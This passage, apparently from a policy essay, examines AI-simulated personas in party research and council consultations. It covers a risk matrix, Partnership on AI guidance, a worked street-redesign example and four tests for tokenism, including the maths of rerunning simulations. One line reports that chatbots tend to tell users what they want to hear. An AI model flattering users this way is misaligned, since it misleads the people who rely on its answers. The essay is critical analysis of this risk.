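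- **G2:** either kind of persona, with a quick round of human input to correct it
- **G3:** real people in a group with some AI participants or an AI moderator
- **G4:** an entirely human group, with AI assisting the researchers

| Purpose | R0: internal learning | R1: limited and reversible | R2: high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1: how views form | G4 | G4 | G4 |
| Mode 2: comparing options | G0–G1 | G1–G2 | At least G2, plus live testing before use |

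The three Mode 1 cells are the same because the weaknesses of simulated groups, such as too much agreement and the loss of minority views, affect what the party wants to observe. This is true even when the stakes are low, so a party that only wants to learn for its own benefit how voters talk about immigration still needs to listen to real voters.

The Mode 2 cells become stricter from left to right. At R0, a strategist can ask prompted personas to compare ten slogans and draw up a rough shortlist from the answers. At R1, the personas need real data behind them and, where possible, people to correct their assumptions. At R2, the party can use a simulation for ideas about what to test next, but it needs human groups or experiments before it acts. Novelli told Karpas that some decisions, such as joining an alliance, are too risky to base on simulated groups. Under the matrix, the party returns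 to live groups at any stage if there is a scandal or a change of leader, or if the discussion turns up an unexpected issue.

The paper's own worked example shows that even a "sandbox" decision can be final for the option it removes. An imaginary party tests messages A, B and C on data-anchored personas, at R0 because the results only narrow the field internally. The personas rank A first, B second and C last. The party then runs three live groups, which respond most strongly to B, and builds its campaign around that message. The paper's account of the live stage never mentions C, so the party seems to have dropped it based on the personas' ranking alone, even though that ranking put A and B in a different order from real voters. If a council discarded a street design this way, residents might never learn that it had existed.

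The organiser also sets the risk level and can save money by setting it low. Novelli and colleagues recognise related dangers inside parties, including "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports it. They recommend having different teams commission and interpret a simulation, giving someone the power to demand human groups, and having outsiders audit high-stakes uses.

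For a council, the matrix would require real people for much of a consultation, because asking residents what matters to them about their street is closer to Mode 1 than to Mode 2. But the matrix grades only the evidence, and doesn't assess how much power residents have over the decision. A council could follow it fully, hold excellent focus groups with real people and then ignore them, and it would be no higher than Arnstein's fourth rung.

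Partnership on AI's *Emerging Technology for Public Engagement* comes closer to the question of power. The organisation, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, wrote the guidance for AI developers who want to involve the public. It asks four things about any tool:

1. Which parts of the engagement process does it complement or replace?
2. Which aspects of human judgement and interaction does it complement or replace?
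3. Can people use it responsibly, for example with transparency, consent and respect for privacy?
4. Does it leave human participants more or less able to make decisions?

Partnership on AI considers synthetic participants useful for preparing an engagement. They can reveal glaring problems in a draft activity or questionnaire, suggest kinds of people the organiser has overlooked, give a rough overview of a community, and let inexperienced staff practise. It mainly warns that one purpose of engagement is to discover experiences nobody has yet documented. It adds that atypical experiences often signal a problem, and that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear.

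Unlike the matrix, the fourth question would identify a council that ignores its focus groups. But the guidance gives no thresholds, so an organiser who answers "less able" can carry on anyway. A council could sensibly use the matrix to decide when it needs people and the four questions to check what those people can do once they arrive.

### The record without the participation

Organisations usually prove that participation took place by citing outputs such as workshops held, submissions received and themes identified. The facilitator Will Allen observes in *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* (Learning for Sustainability, 2026) that AI can now generate much of this material in minutes. An organisation acting in good faith could meet every reporting requirement and produce better documents than ever, with nothing in them to suggest that anything was missing.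 The documents would not record, for example, whether people worked through a disagreement or influenced how the organisation framed the issue.

Allen is mainly concerned with AI that transcribes and summarises real meetings. A simulated panel takes the problem further because it can generate the meeting too. A council could file a transcript, a list of themes and vivid quotations about a street without any resident having discussed it, and an auditor who checked only that the file was complete would pass it.

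There is also a serious case for simulated panels, because many officials have neither the time nor the money to ask anyone. Without a panel, they would rely on their own guesses or on whoever calls most often. Novelli and colleagues accept that cheap simulation may be a net gain for parties with no tradition of listening to voters in depth. Allen also grants that three evening meetings and a hundred-page discussion document are unpaid work, which falls hardest on people with the least time. Using a panel to catch the obvious mistakes could spare residents some of this work.

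Whether officials gain or residents lose depends on what the panel replaces. A council might have ten street schemes a year, hold meetings about four of them and decide the other six in the office. If it runs panels on all ten and keeps the four meetings, officials have extra information about every scheme and residents have lost nothing. If the panels replace the meetings, residents have lost their say on four schemes, probably the most disputed ones. An annual report that claimed "stakeholder input on all ten schemes" would be no more accurate in one case than in the other.

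Displacement may also happen gradually. Novelli and colleagues expect strategists under pressure to choose results that arrive in hours over groups that take weeks to organise, even if they act in good faith. After several campaigns, staff would be out of practice at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm, or at noticing when a silence matters. Critics could reply that people had similar worries about calculators and satnavs, or that the experienced researchers will still be on the payroll. Novelli and colleagues answer that nobody can rebuild these skills in the middle of a crisis, and that experts have no effect on decisions if nobody consults them. This is a prediction, but a council could easily check it by counting how many of its planners have spoken to residents in the past year.

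### One street redesigned three ways

Suppose the council wants to remove 40 of the 60 parking spaces on a shopping street to make room for trees, benches and a cycle lane. It has three possible layouts and a panel of 200 personas.

In the first version, the council uses only the simulation. Of the personas, 58 per cent prefer the second layout, and several complain about deliveries. The council adds two loading bays, approves the layout and posts a notice on the lamp posts. If the council only announces the decision in the notice, it has informed residents. If it claims that the design "reflects the views of 200 local stakeholders", it is manipulating them. Either way, residents can change the decision only by going to court or voting the council out.

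In the second version, the council runs the panel before choosing a layout and uses the personas' complaints to improve the leaflet, which now gives the cost and explains where vans would unload. It then consults residents for eight weeks on all three layouts and on leaving the street alone. A driver who takes patients to dialysis writes that the second layout removes the only place where he can stop near the clinic door. No persona had mentioned this. The council moves a bench and gives him a space. This is consultation, since the council could have ignored him, but he had a real chance to change the design.

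In the third version, the council consults first and receives 400 replies, of which 45 per cent support the scheme. Hardly any of the replies come from renters or people who work at night. The council gives the replies to a model and asks who is missing and what they might raise. One suggestion is that night workers might worry about walking past the new trees in the dark. This prompts officials to speak to hospital workers at the end of a shift, who aren't bothered by the trees but say that the proposed cycle racks would block the shortest way to the first bus.

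The third version can also go badly. Instead of visiting the hospital, the council could fill the gap with 200 simulated renters, of whom 70 per cent support the scheme:

(400 × 0.45 + 200 × 0.70) ÷ 600 = 53.3 per cent

All the extra support that turned a minority into a majority came from the model, not from residents. The council might call this a correction for unequal turnout, but it differs from weighting the replies of real renters, which can be a legitimate way to make that correction. The temptation to add simulated support will probably grow, because the survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine human and synthetic panels on one platform, according to 50+1.

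| How the council runs it | Rung | What residents could change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only, announced as a decision | Informing | Nothing |
| Simulation only, presented as residents' views | Manipulation | Nothing |
| Simulation, then consultation on open options | Consultation | Whatever the council agrees to change |
| Consultation, then simulation to find gaps, then visits | Consultation, with wider reach | The same, with more people able to ask |
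| Consultation, with personas added to the count | Consultation, with a distorted result | Less, because simulated votes offset theirs |

Whatever order the council takes the steps in, the process reaches no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder. To reach partnership, the council would have to give up some control, for example by agreeing in advance not to approve a layout until a residents' committee has accepted the parking plan. It could do this with or without a simulated panel.

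### Four tests for tokenism

The street example suggests four things to check when an organiser has used a simulated panel.

**How does the organiser describe the panel to the public?** Someone who reads only the headline should be able to tell that no resident answered. Heartland Forward's announcement fails this test. Words such as "respondents", "report" and "support" imply that people answered, so the organiser should state next to the number that a model predicted the result.

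**Did the panel displace engagement that the organiser had planned?** Outsiders can seldom prove this, because a council needn't announce that it has dropped a meeting. Checking would be easier if councils published their engagement plan and budget for a scheme before running any simulation. Without a published plan, residents could compare the scheme with the last similar one. If the earlier scheme had two public meetings and the new one has only a panel and a web page, the council should explain the change.

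**Can real people correct it?** Luo and colleagues say that before a simulation informs any recommendation, the affected communities should receive the results in plain language, an account of what the model can't capture, and a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation. They also want someone other than the commissioning body to control the validation. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets similar standards for AI that summarises what people have said, including that the people represented can challenge the summary and others can trace it back to the evidence. A simulated panel has no original comments to trace, so the right to challenge it matters even more. Corrections also need to have some effect. If renters say their persona is wrong, the council should withdraw the claim rather than publish it with their complaint in an appendix.

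**Could an unwelcome result alter the decision?** This is the hardest test to pass and the closest to Arnstein's own concern. It applies first to the panel, because an organiser can keep rerunning a simulation until it likes the answer. Suppose each of the 200 personas has a 47 per cent chance of supporting the scheme. A single run will show a majority in favour about 18 per cent of the time. If the council runs the panel ten times, the chance of getting at least one such majority is:

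1 − (1 − 0.18)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

The council should therefore keep a log of every run and publish all of them or none.

The test applies more strongly to what residents say. Before opening a consultation, the council could list the responses that would make it change the layout, delay the scheme or drop it, and publish the list with the leaflet. A confirmed danger to pedestrians might be enough by itself, while dislike of the benches might not. If officials can't think of any response that would change their plans, they should announce the scheme as a decision instead of sending residents a questionnaire.
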